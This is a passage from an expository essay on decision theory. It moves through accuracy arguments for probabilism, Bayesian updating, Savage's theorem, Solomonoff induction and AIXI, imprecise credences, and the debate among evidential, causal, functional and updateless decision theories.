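If it stays dry, the penalty is also 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The commuter could therefore have known, without looking outside, that these credences were closer to the truth. In general, any incoherent credences score worse in every possible case than some coherent ones, and no coherent credences have this fault.

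The result depends on how we measure the gap. If the penalty were the plain distance, without squaring, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as 0.5 and 0.5. Defenders reject plain distance because it rewards exaggeration. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for that credence but only 0.40 for being certain of rain. Under the Brier score, they would expect 0.24 for their actual credence and 0.40 for certainty, so they have no reason to exaggerate. A measure is "strictly proper" if anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others, and the theorem covers all continuous measures of this kind. Discouraging exaggeration is a good reason to prefer them, but the definition makes its guarantee only for coherent credences, so it favours coherence from the start.

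Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose a person knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The coherent credences that beat these in both cases all put heads somewhere between about 0.53 and 0.57, so improving accuracy for certain means abandoning the one credence that matched the evidence. I doubt that this is

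 a real conflict, a defender might reply, because anyone who knows the chance of heads can work out that tails has a chance of 0.3. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 fit all the evidence and are coherent.

Hilary Greaves's objection is harder to answer. In her example, which Konek and Levinstein discuss at length in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5*x*. If Emily is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her best credences about them give her a total Brier penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out, she can predict this perfectly, and her only penalty is 1 for denying what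 she sees. The second penalty is smaller, so maximising accuracy seems to require an absurd belief.

Konek and Levinstein reply that beliefs should fit the world, whereas actions should change it. Adopting the absurd belief would be an effective action for someone who wanted only accuracy. But once Emily held it, she would know that a different set of credences, which acknowledged the child, fitted the world better than her own. The reply saves the argument by giving up the simple idea that rational believers do whatever makes their beliefs most accurate.

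### Updating on dark clouds

Coherence applies to credences at one moment. To learn, an agent also needs a rule for changing them. Write P(H | E) for the credence in a hypothesis H on the supposition that some evidence E is true. It is the share of the credence in E that also goes to H:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

In the same way, P(E | H) = P(H and E) / P(H), so P(H and E) = P(E | H) × P(H). Substituting this into the first equation gives Bayes' rule:

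P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior, the credence before seeing the evidence. Suppose the commuter's prior for rain is 0.3, and that they see dark clouds on 80% of mornings before rain and on 20% of mornings before a dry day. Their credence in seeing dark clouds is then (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.38, and their credence in rain after seeing them is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If there are no dark clouds, their credence in rain falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.

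The commuter's threshold of 0.25 lies between these two credences, so the commuter will now take the umbrella under dark clouds and leave it otherwise. That raises their expected utility from 74 to 81.6. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser who updates this way never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence.

The principle that the commuter's new credence ought to equal the old conditional one is called conditionalization. The algebra doesn't establish it, but *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits David Lewis with a Dutch book for it. Suppose the commuter plans to raise the credence in rain only to 0.5 on seeing dark clouds. Before they look, a bookmaker sells them a ticket for 63 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if there are no dark clouds. The bookmaker also sells them, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 13 cents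 if there are dark clouds. Both prices are fair, to the nearest cent. If dark clouds appear, the bookmaker buys back the rain ticket for 50 cents, which the commuter now considers fair. The commuter has lost 13 cents on that ticket and collects 13 cents from the other, so they lose the 5 cents they paid for the second ticket. If no dark clouds appear, they get the refund and again lose the 5 cents.

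Accuracy supports the same rule. Greaves and David Wallace proved that the plans with the best expected accuracy, calculated from the agent's present credences, are exactly those that follow conditionalization. Their proof assumes that the agent will become certain of one true item from a list known in advance, but much real evidence isn't like that. A glimpse of the sky through a dirty window might make the commuter fairly confident of dark clouds but not certain, and philosophers disagree about how to update in such cases.

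### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, derived credences and utilities together in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies seven axioms, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from exactly one set of coherent credences and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale.

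The commuter's credences can be found by offering a choice between bets. Suppose the commuter can win $100 if it rains, or $100 if a draw from a hundred numbered tickets gives one of the first twenty. If they choose rain, their credence in rain is above 0.2. The number of winning tickets is then raised until they are indifferent, and their credence is the fraction of tickets that win at that point. Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's most famous axiom, states in which two acts have the same outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. The usual Allais choices violate this principle, as they do independence.

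The method works only if a prize is worth the same in every state. If the prize were an umbrella, choosing to win it in the rain might show that the commuter expects rain, or only that they would want an umbrella if it rained. Konek and Levinstein point out that Savage's theory also applies only when the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states. David Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) raises a more basic objection, that both this kind of theorem and Dutch books depend on tying beliefs to preferences, which aren't clearly relevant to whether a belief is reasonable. A person who hates gambling may have reasonable credences that no choice of bets will reveal.

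Savage himself doubted that anyone could apply the theory to everything. Taken literally, it requires an agent to choose once among all possible plans for a whole life, considering every way the world might be. He admitted that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess this way. He recommended the theory for "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of what might matter. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away, and needs to consider only whether the egg is good or rotten.

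But "a six-egg omelette" isn't a final outcome, since its value depends on who comes to breakfast and whether they like eggs. Savage knew this and couldn't give a general rule for choosing a small world that leaves out only what is safe to ignore. He thought the choice was probably a matter of judgement and experience. An agent can therefore satisfy every axiom within its model of a problem and still choose badly because the model left out something important.

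### The same evidence, different conclusions

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and coherence hardly restricts what that prior can be. Three people who agree about how often dark clouds come before rain might start with credences in rain of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9. After seeing the clouds, they would have credences of about 0.04, 0.63 and 0.97. All three are coherent and updated correctly.

More evidence often brings such people closer to agreement. Six independent clues, each as strong as the dark clouds, would take the most sceptical of them from 1% to almost 98%. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows more generally that if an agent's hypotheses include the true one, and it gives that one a prior above zero, its predictions converge on the right probabilities. In the short run, though, the prior can make a large difference.

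The condition about zero matters too. If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely will have a credence of 101/102 in heads on the next toss. Someone who was certain from the start that the coin was fair will still have a credence of 0.5. A third person, who was certain from the start that the coin would land heads exactly a hundred times and then tails forever, will expect tails. None of them has broken a law of probability, but most of us would call the third person's expectation crazy.

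Philosophers disagree about whether rationality rules such people out. Supporters of the uniqueness thesis hold that any body of evidence justifies exactly one set of credences, while permissivists hold that it sometimes justifies several. One proposal for a unique starting point is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same credence. Richard Pettigrew has derived it from accuracy by assuming that an agent should make its worst possible score as good as it can. For instance, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 receive a Brier penalty of at most 0.50, while 0.3 and 0.7 could receive 0.98. Pettigrew's assumption requires the same extreme caution as that of the commuter who carries an umbrella at a 1% chance of rain, and few people would accept it as a general rule.

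Indifference also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Rain has a credence of a half if the alternatives are rain and no rain, but a third if they are rain, snow and neither. Indifference can make evidence useless too. When a watch shows one o'clock, it may be right, it may be two hours slow, or a friend may have set it three hours forward as a joke. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that if all these explanations deserve equal credence, nobody can tell the time from a watch. People trust their watches because they find some explanations more plausible than others before they look.

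### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed in the 1960s that simpler explanations should start with higher credences, and found an exact way to measure simplicity. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode any data at all. The hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The method has four steps:

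1. Consider every possible program.
2. Discard those whose output doesn't begin with the data so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1 next. Each total's share of the whole is the probability of that symbol.

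In symbols, the prior probability of a string *x* is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summing over the programs *p* whose output starts with *x*.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, so it prints 0 next. The other two, of 13 and 14 bits, print 01 three times and then switch to different patterns that begin with 1. The three programs' weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 16/19, or about 84%. The odd patterns can still become probable if later data support them. The method also gives some weight to a coin that switches to tails after a hundred heads, but much less than to one that keeps landing heads.

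Solomonoff induction learns quickly by one standard. If a 100-bit program generates the data, the probabilities that the method gives to wrong symbols add up to no more than about 69, even over an infinite sequence. After enough data, it therefore gives wrong symbols almost no probability.

### From prediction to action

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. It deals with its environment in turns. On each turn AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as sequential decision theory with Solomonoff's prior in place of the unknown true probabilities. It chooses as follows:

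1. Consider every program that could be the environment, taking actions as input and producing observations and rewards.
2. Discard those that don't fit everything that has happened so far.
3. Weight the rest by 2 to the power of minus their length, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
4. For each available action, work out the total future reward under each program, assuming that AIXI will also choose best on later turns given what it will have seen by then.
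5. Average these totals using the weights, and take the action with the highest average.

Suppose AIXI has one turn left and two buttons to choose from, and only two programs still fit what it has observed. Under a 10-bit program, the red button gives a reward of 0.1 and the blue one gives nothing. Under a 12-bit program, the blue button gives 1 and the red one gives nothing. The programs' weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so red is worth 0.08 on average and blue is worth 0.2. AIXI presses blue, even though it thinks blue has an 80% chance of giving nothing. The calculation is the same as in the umbrella example, except that the prior comes from the lengths of the programs instead of being chosen for the case. With many turns left, AIXI would also count what it could learn from each button, so it would explore when it expected the information to bring more reward later.

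In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments using the universal prior. Another agent can still get more reward than AIXI in a particular environment. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises the average, so the claim is interesting only to the extent that the universal prior is a good way to weight environments.

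### Why no computer can run it

Nobody could build AIXI, because computing its weights requires knowing which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. A short program that has run for a million years without printing anything might still print something in the next second, and its weight could be large enough to change the decision.

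Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even a program that can keep revising its guess about what AIXI, as usually defined, would do cannot be guaranteed to settle eventually on the right answer. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and no finite amount of checking can establish a tie. They also give a version that comes as close to the best expected reward as anyone likes and that a computer can approach by running for longer, although nobody can know when it has run long enough.

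A limited version called AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. A more practical approximation learned simple games such as noughts and crosses and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. But according to Genewein and colleagues, the computation needed for steady gains from brute-force approximations grows very rapidly. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text may itself be a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method, but leave open how close the resemblance is.

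There may be no best agent among those that a computer can run. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, compares this on its page *Ideal agent* to the fractions below pi, none of which is the largest. If so, "be as much like AIXI as possible" is a goal that no one can meet.

### How a bad prior can trap AIXI

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as a task may take one line in one programming language and fifty in another. This matters little for prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines adds only a limited number of errors.

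For an agent that acts, the choice of machine can have permanent effects. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with what they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as staying in one room. They then construct a universal prior that gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent stays in the room but never rewards it again once it leaves. While the agent stays, everything it sees fits this environment as well as the normal ones, so the evidence never lowers that weight.

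Suppose future reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the prior gives the threat a weight of 10/11. Leaving is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would bring the maximum reward when the threat is false. If staying is always worth 0.11, AIXI never leaves, even though it is perfectly coherent, updates by Bayes' rule and gives some credence to every computable environment. The guarantee that the prior's influence fades with evidence doesn't help, because it applies to predictions about what the agent sees, and AIXI never sees what happens when it leaves.

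Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, under which every action looks equally good to an AIXI with a finite lifetime. They admit that the machine behind it is unnatural, since it has no programs shorter than that lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl from acting at all. These priors are hard to dismiss as contrived to make the agents fail, because nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the machine chosen. Under a different machine's prior, it can score close to the minimum on the measure of intelligence that it was supposed to maximise.

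*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually leave the room and find out whether the threat was real. If it was, the agent would lose everything. An agent can't work out which actions are safe to test from coherence alone, so it needs a prior that is roughly right about danger before it has any experience of it.

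### The Ellsberg urn

Solomonoff's answer to the problem of priors was to pick one for everybody. Another answer is to refuse to pick just one. The case for this usually starts with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described in 1961. It contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a person can choose between bets that pay $100:

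| | Red (30) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet 2 | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Bet 3 | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Bet 4 | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No coherent credences fit both preferences. The first implies that they think red is more likely than black. The second implies that they think black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and so that black is more likely than red. Unlike the Allais choices, these bets involve only one prize, so attitudes to larger and smaller sums can't explain the pattern. People seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones.

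An agent with imprecise credences has a set of coherent credence functions instead of one. For the urn, the set could include every function that gives red a third and black anything from 0 to two-thirds. One way to choose is to judge each bet by its lowest expected value across the set. By that rule, the four bets are worth about $33, $0, $33 and $67, which matches what people prefer.

Explaining the pattern doesn't make it rational, but there is a better argument for imprecise credences. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 that a well-tested coin will land heads and the same credence that an unfamiliar company will survive the decade, though the first rests on thousands of tosses and the second on almost nothing. A range can show this difference. A defender of precise credences can answer that the difference shows up in how easily new evidence would move each number. Ten heads in a row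 would barely change the credence about the coin, whereas a glance at the company's accounts could change the other one a lot. This is true, but the defender still has to give an exact number for the company today, which the evidence does nothing to support.

Adam Elga objects that agents with imprecise credences may turn down free money. Suppose someone's credence in a claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it's false. Another wins $15 if it's true and loses $10 if it's false. Taking both guarantees $5. But each bet alone has a negative expected value at some credence in the range, so someone who considers bets one at a time and judges each by its worst case will refuse both. They could avoid this by planning for the two bets together, much as Thornley's collector avoids paying for an egg they already own. The objection therefore counts more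 against judging bets one at a time by their worst case than against having imprecise credences.

Learning can also make such an agent less certain about things it seemed to know. Say a friend draws a ball from the 60 that are black or yellow, and the agent's credence in black ranges from 0 to 1. The friend also tosses a fair coin and reports only that the results "match", meaning either black and heads or yellow and tails. For each function in the set, the credence in heads now equals the credence in black, so the agent's credence in heads has gone from exactly a half to the whole range from 0 to 1. A report that the results didn't match would have had the same effect, so the agent knows before hearing the report that it will lose its precise credence in heads. This is an odd way to learn, though some philosophers accept it because heads really has become tied to something the agent knows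 nothing about.

An agent that uses a range of priors still has to choose which ones to include. A set of every coherent prior would include the prior of the person who expects tails after a hundred heads, and that of someone who was certain from the start that every toss would land heads. After those hundred heads, the set would still allow any credence from 0 to 1 in heads on the next toss. To learn anything from the coin, the agent has to exclude some of those priors, and the laws of probability don't determine which.

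## Disagreement over the rule for choosing

Even if an agent has complete and consistent preferences, has settled on a prior, and updates correctly, two philosophers who accept all its credences and utilities may still disagree about what it should do. Expected utility averages over what would happen if the agent took each option, and people can read "what would happen if" in different ways. Every reading gives the same answer for the commuter with the umbrella, but the answers can differ when somebody has already predicted the agent's choice.

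### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box, A, contains $1,000, and an opaque box, B, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what the agent will do, and she put the million in B only if she expected the agent to leave A. Nothing can now change what is in the boxes. For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

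| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Someone who takes only B has a 99% chance of finding the million, so that choice seems to be worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both will probably find B empty, so that choice seems to be worth (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000. With these prizes, taking only B is worth more by this calculation as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

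But the million is already either in box B or not. Taking both boxes gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Taking both is $1,000 better in either case, so a friend who could see inside B would advise it whatever was there. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the principle behind this argument, that nobody should choose an act they know would leave them worse off than some alternative they can identify.

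### Evidence or causes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should take the option it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. The value of an option *a* is

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summing over the possible outcomes *o*,

where P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's credence in the outcome on the supposition that it chooses *a*. Taking only B would be excellent news about what is in B, so an evidential agent does that.

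Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the choice would bring about. In the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, the value of an option is

Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*).

To work out P(*o* | do(*a*)), the agent imagines setting its own action to *a*, adjusts whatever that action causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. The choice doesn't affect what is in B, so the agent's credence that B is full, *p*, is the same for both options. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

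Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she had taken the $1, we might guess she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $1 without such a reason, she would be $99 poorer.

### Cancer and termites

The causal view does better in a case that has the same structure but no predictor. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the evidential values are again $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. An evidential agent therefore doesn't smoke, although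 refraining can't lower its risk of cancer.

Defenders of EDT reply that the agent would notice the urge to smoke before deciding. The urge already reveals the lesion, so the decision provides no further evidence of it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence and advise philosophers to drop the example, because it only works if the agent doesn't know its own desires.

They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer, who predicts people perfectly, finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000, and explains that he sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound. An evidential agent therefore pays, although paying doesn't affect whether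 the house has termites.

An evidential theorist can point out that, among the people who receive the letter, those who pay are $999,000 better off than those who refuse. The same kind of evidence favours taking one box, so anyone who relies on it there needs a reason to reject it here. One reason is that people who would pay lose more on average when those who never receive the letter are counted too. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. People who would refuse lose an average of $10,000, all of it to termites. People who would pay lose just as much to termites and also send the blackmailer $1,000 whenever the house is sound, so they lose an average of $10,990.

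### A meeting with Death

A causal agent throws the letter away, but it has trouble with a predictor it can't escape. In one example, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Death has correctly predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000. Since he will die in either city, it seems obvious that he should stay and save the $1,000.

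But a causal agent assumes that his choice doesn't affect where Death is. When he expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo seems safer, and when he expects to flee, Damascus seems safer. James Joyce, who devised the accuracy argument for probabilism, recommends adjusting the credences until neither city looks better. This happens when the man is 50.05% confident that he will stay, and therefore that Death will be in Damascus. Each option then seems worth $499,500.

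Now someone offers him, for $1, a coin that even Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide, he really will have a 50% chance of living, which is worth $499,500 after subtracting the average cost of the journey. He already values his own choice at that much, so he won't pay $1 for the coin, although he knows that he is certain to die without it.

Losses of this kind can happen without a supernatural predictor. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) cites a case by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, two computer scientists. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and she is right 75% of the time. The buyer must think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3, so a causal agent expects to make at least 50 cents by buying that box. But the box he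 buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

Schwarz doesn't accept that such cases refute CDT, and writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he knows of no problem in which the theory, properly stated, gives a bad answer. A causal theorist can insist that Death is already bound for one of the cities, so a man who dies in Damascus would have lived if he had gone to Aleppo. This is consistent, but I find it hard to see how it could justify refusing the coin.

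Some philosophers want to replace both causal and evidential decision theory. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory while examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood looks for a theory that stays close to causal decision theory but avoids its counterexamples.

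### Parfit's hitchhiker

Both theories seem to fail in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent that values its life at the equivalent of $1,000,000 is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a lift to the city if it promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect a false promise with 99% accuracy.

Once in the city, a causal agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent also sees no reason to pay, because it already knows it is safe and paying would only be evidence that it was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. An agent that wouldn't pay has an expected loss of $990,000, compared with only $10,990 for one that would. The smaller figure combines a 99% chance of paying $1,000 with a 1% chance that the driver misjudges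 the agent and leaves it in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) for such cases. They treat a decision as the output of a function, a fixed procedure that turns beliefs and goals into actions. The agent considers what would follow if this procedure had one output or another:

Σ P(*o* | do(FDT = *a*)) × U(*o*),

where "FDT = *a*" means that the procedure's output is *a*, given what the agent believes and has observed.

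They compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336. Similarly, the driver's judgement in the desert and the agent's decision in the city both depend on the agent's procedure. If the procedure's output were "don't pay", the driver would probably have noticed and driven off. A functional agent therefore pays, and for the same reason it takes only box B. But it smokes and ignores the termite letter, because neither a lesion nor an infestation depends on its procedure. It also stays in Damascus.

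*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends the theory with new counterexamples to its rivals. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, quotes a correspondent who sees less to disagree about. The correspondent thinks that people's decision theories are fine, but that people don't know how to write down a problem that contains a very good predictor.

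### Choosing before looking

The functional agent pays in the city even though it already knows that it is safe. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described on the online forum LessWrong, makes this feature explicit. A policy *f* assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Before looking at anything, the agent calculates the value of every policy, using a formula that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes as

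EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*).

Here *E* is a way that events might go, and M(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows policy *f*. The agent picks the best policy, makes its observation, and then takes the action that the policy assigns to that observation.

Counterfactual mugging is the example that most clearly separates this theory from its rivals. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have given him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks for the $100. According to LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails, though before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays the $100 even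 though it gets nothing in return.

Its defenders think this drawback is worth accepting for an agent that never needs to bind itself in advance or avoid information. An evidential agent sometimes wants to avoid information. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, the agent would take both when it saw that B was full. The predictor would foresee this and leave B empty, so the agent would pay someone to blindfold it.

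The philosopher William MacAskill suspected that an updateless agent would also ignore ordinary evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. Avocado is still the better choice according to their earlier beliefs. Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied that the best policy according to those beliefs is to eat whichever they turn out to like. An updateless agent can therefore learn, but it still gives weight to possibilities it now knows didn't happen, in proportion to its original prior, which makes a bad prior even more harmful.

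*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) points out that this debate mixes two disputes, one over whether correlations or only causes should count, and the other over whether to judge a choice from before or after the evidence. A person could, for instance, combine evidential decision theory (EDT) with an updateless view.

### The bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the person slowly to death if they take it. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of this person and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if the simulation took the right-hand one. She left a note saying she had predicted that the person would take the right-hand box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

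If the simulation saw the same note, a functional agent takes the left-hand box. It does so because, if its procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen that and not planted the bomb, and the agent would have saved $100. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect the principle that an agent certain of what each option will lead to should take the one with the best result. Schwarz similarly argues that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, even though people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because this person already has been.

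Demski replies that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge the agents on the whole arrangement. Out of a trillion trillion people who would go left, about one meets a bomb and the rest save $100 each, so going left is the better policy unless burning to death is as bad as losing $100 trillion trillion. *Pragmatic FDT* compares the victim to a company that never pays ransoms, and so deters most extortionists but loses its data if one attacks by mistake. The post concludes that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle which is correct.

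The comparison is flawed because a company that refuses can hope that other extortionists will hear about it, while MacAskill's last person will never meet another predictor. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such a person is keeping a commitment that was once sensible to make, rather than choosing rationally. This is easier to believe, but accepting it means accepting MacAskill's point about the choice itself.

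### When two things run the same procedure

MacAskill also doubts that FDT has definite implications. Suppose a predictor relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so an agent following FDT should presumably take both boxes, even though the evidence linking choice and prediction may be as good as if she were. As her method becomes more sophisticated, the agent must at some point suddenly switch to one box. It's also unclear when two devices run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign on exactly the answers where ours shows none. Whether the two do the same sum depends on what people in that country mean by the sign.

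Another difficulty is that a procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing it were different is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for working out what depends on a procedure's output, and consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

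*Pragmatic FDT* proposes a way around this problem. The agent looks for things that demonstrably respond as its own procedure does, such as a copy of its code, and takes the link into account only if it can gain by doing so. Otherwise it follows CDT. This makes the theory more usable, but two agents with the same goals may choose differently because one is better at finding such links.

### Judging theories by who wins

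For Yudkowsky and Soares, the best argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. They think it would be strange if loving parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their daughter in case she did worse by following it. But whether functional agents win depends on what we hold fixed when we compare them with others. The termite figures below again assume that one house in a hundred is infested:

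| Case | Better act, given what has already happened | Better policy, judged before any prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Only B, by $979,000 |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Not paying, by $1,000 | Paying, by $979,010 |
| Termite letter | Refusing, by $1,000 | Refusing, by $990 |
| Bomb | Right, at a cost of $100 | Left, by almost $100 |

Causal theorists use the middle column. They say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that people who take one box are rich because she gave them better boxes to choose from. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They add that the argument for taking both assumes the choice could change while an accurate prediction of it stayed the same, which they deny. MacAskill answers that each side uses its own notion of expected utility, so each theory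 does best by its own standard.

Which theory does best also depends on which problems count as fair tests. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) describes an imaginary government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory (FDT). FDT's defenders call such cases unfair, and claim only that FDT does best when the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't define fairness precisely. If someone punished everyone who acted the same way as a copy of an FDT agent, the FDT agent would always lose, even though the punishment was for its behaviour. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist could also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the prize depends on a box whose contents the agent can't affect.

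Schwarz also has an example in which nobody punishes anyone. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having a child, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So an agent who follows FDT has the child and is miserable, while a causal agent in the same position remains childless and avoids that misery. One reader objected that the father must then have reasoned about the grandfather in the same way, and so on forever. Schwarz replied that he never meant the link between father and son to be perfect.

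### Does winning give any guidance?

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* that the goal of performing well gives very little guidance about how to form beliefs or make decisions. They consider several definitions of performing well. One is avoiding a guaranteed loss, which an agent can do with almost any prior and utility function, or with imprecise credences if it plans ahead.

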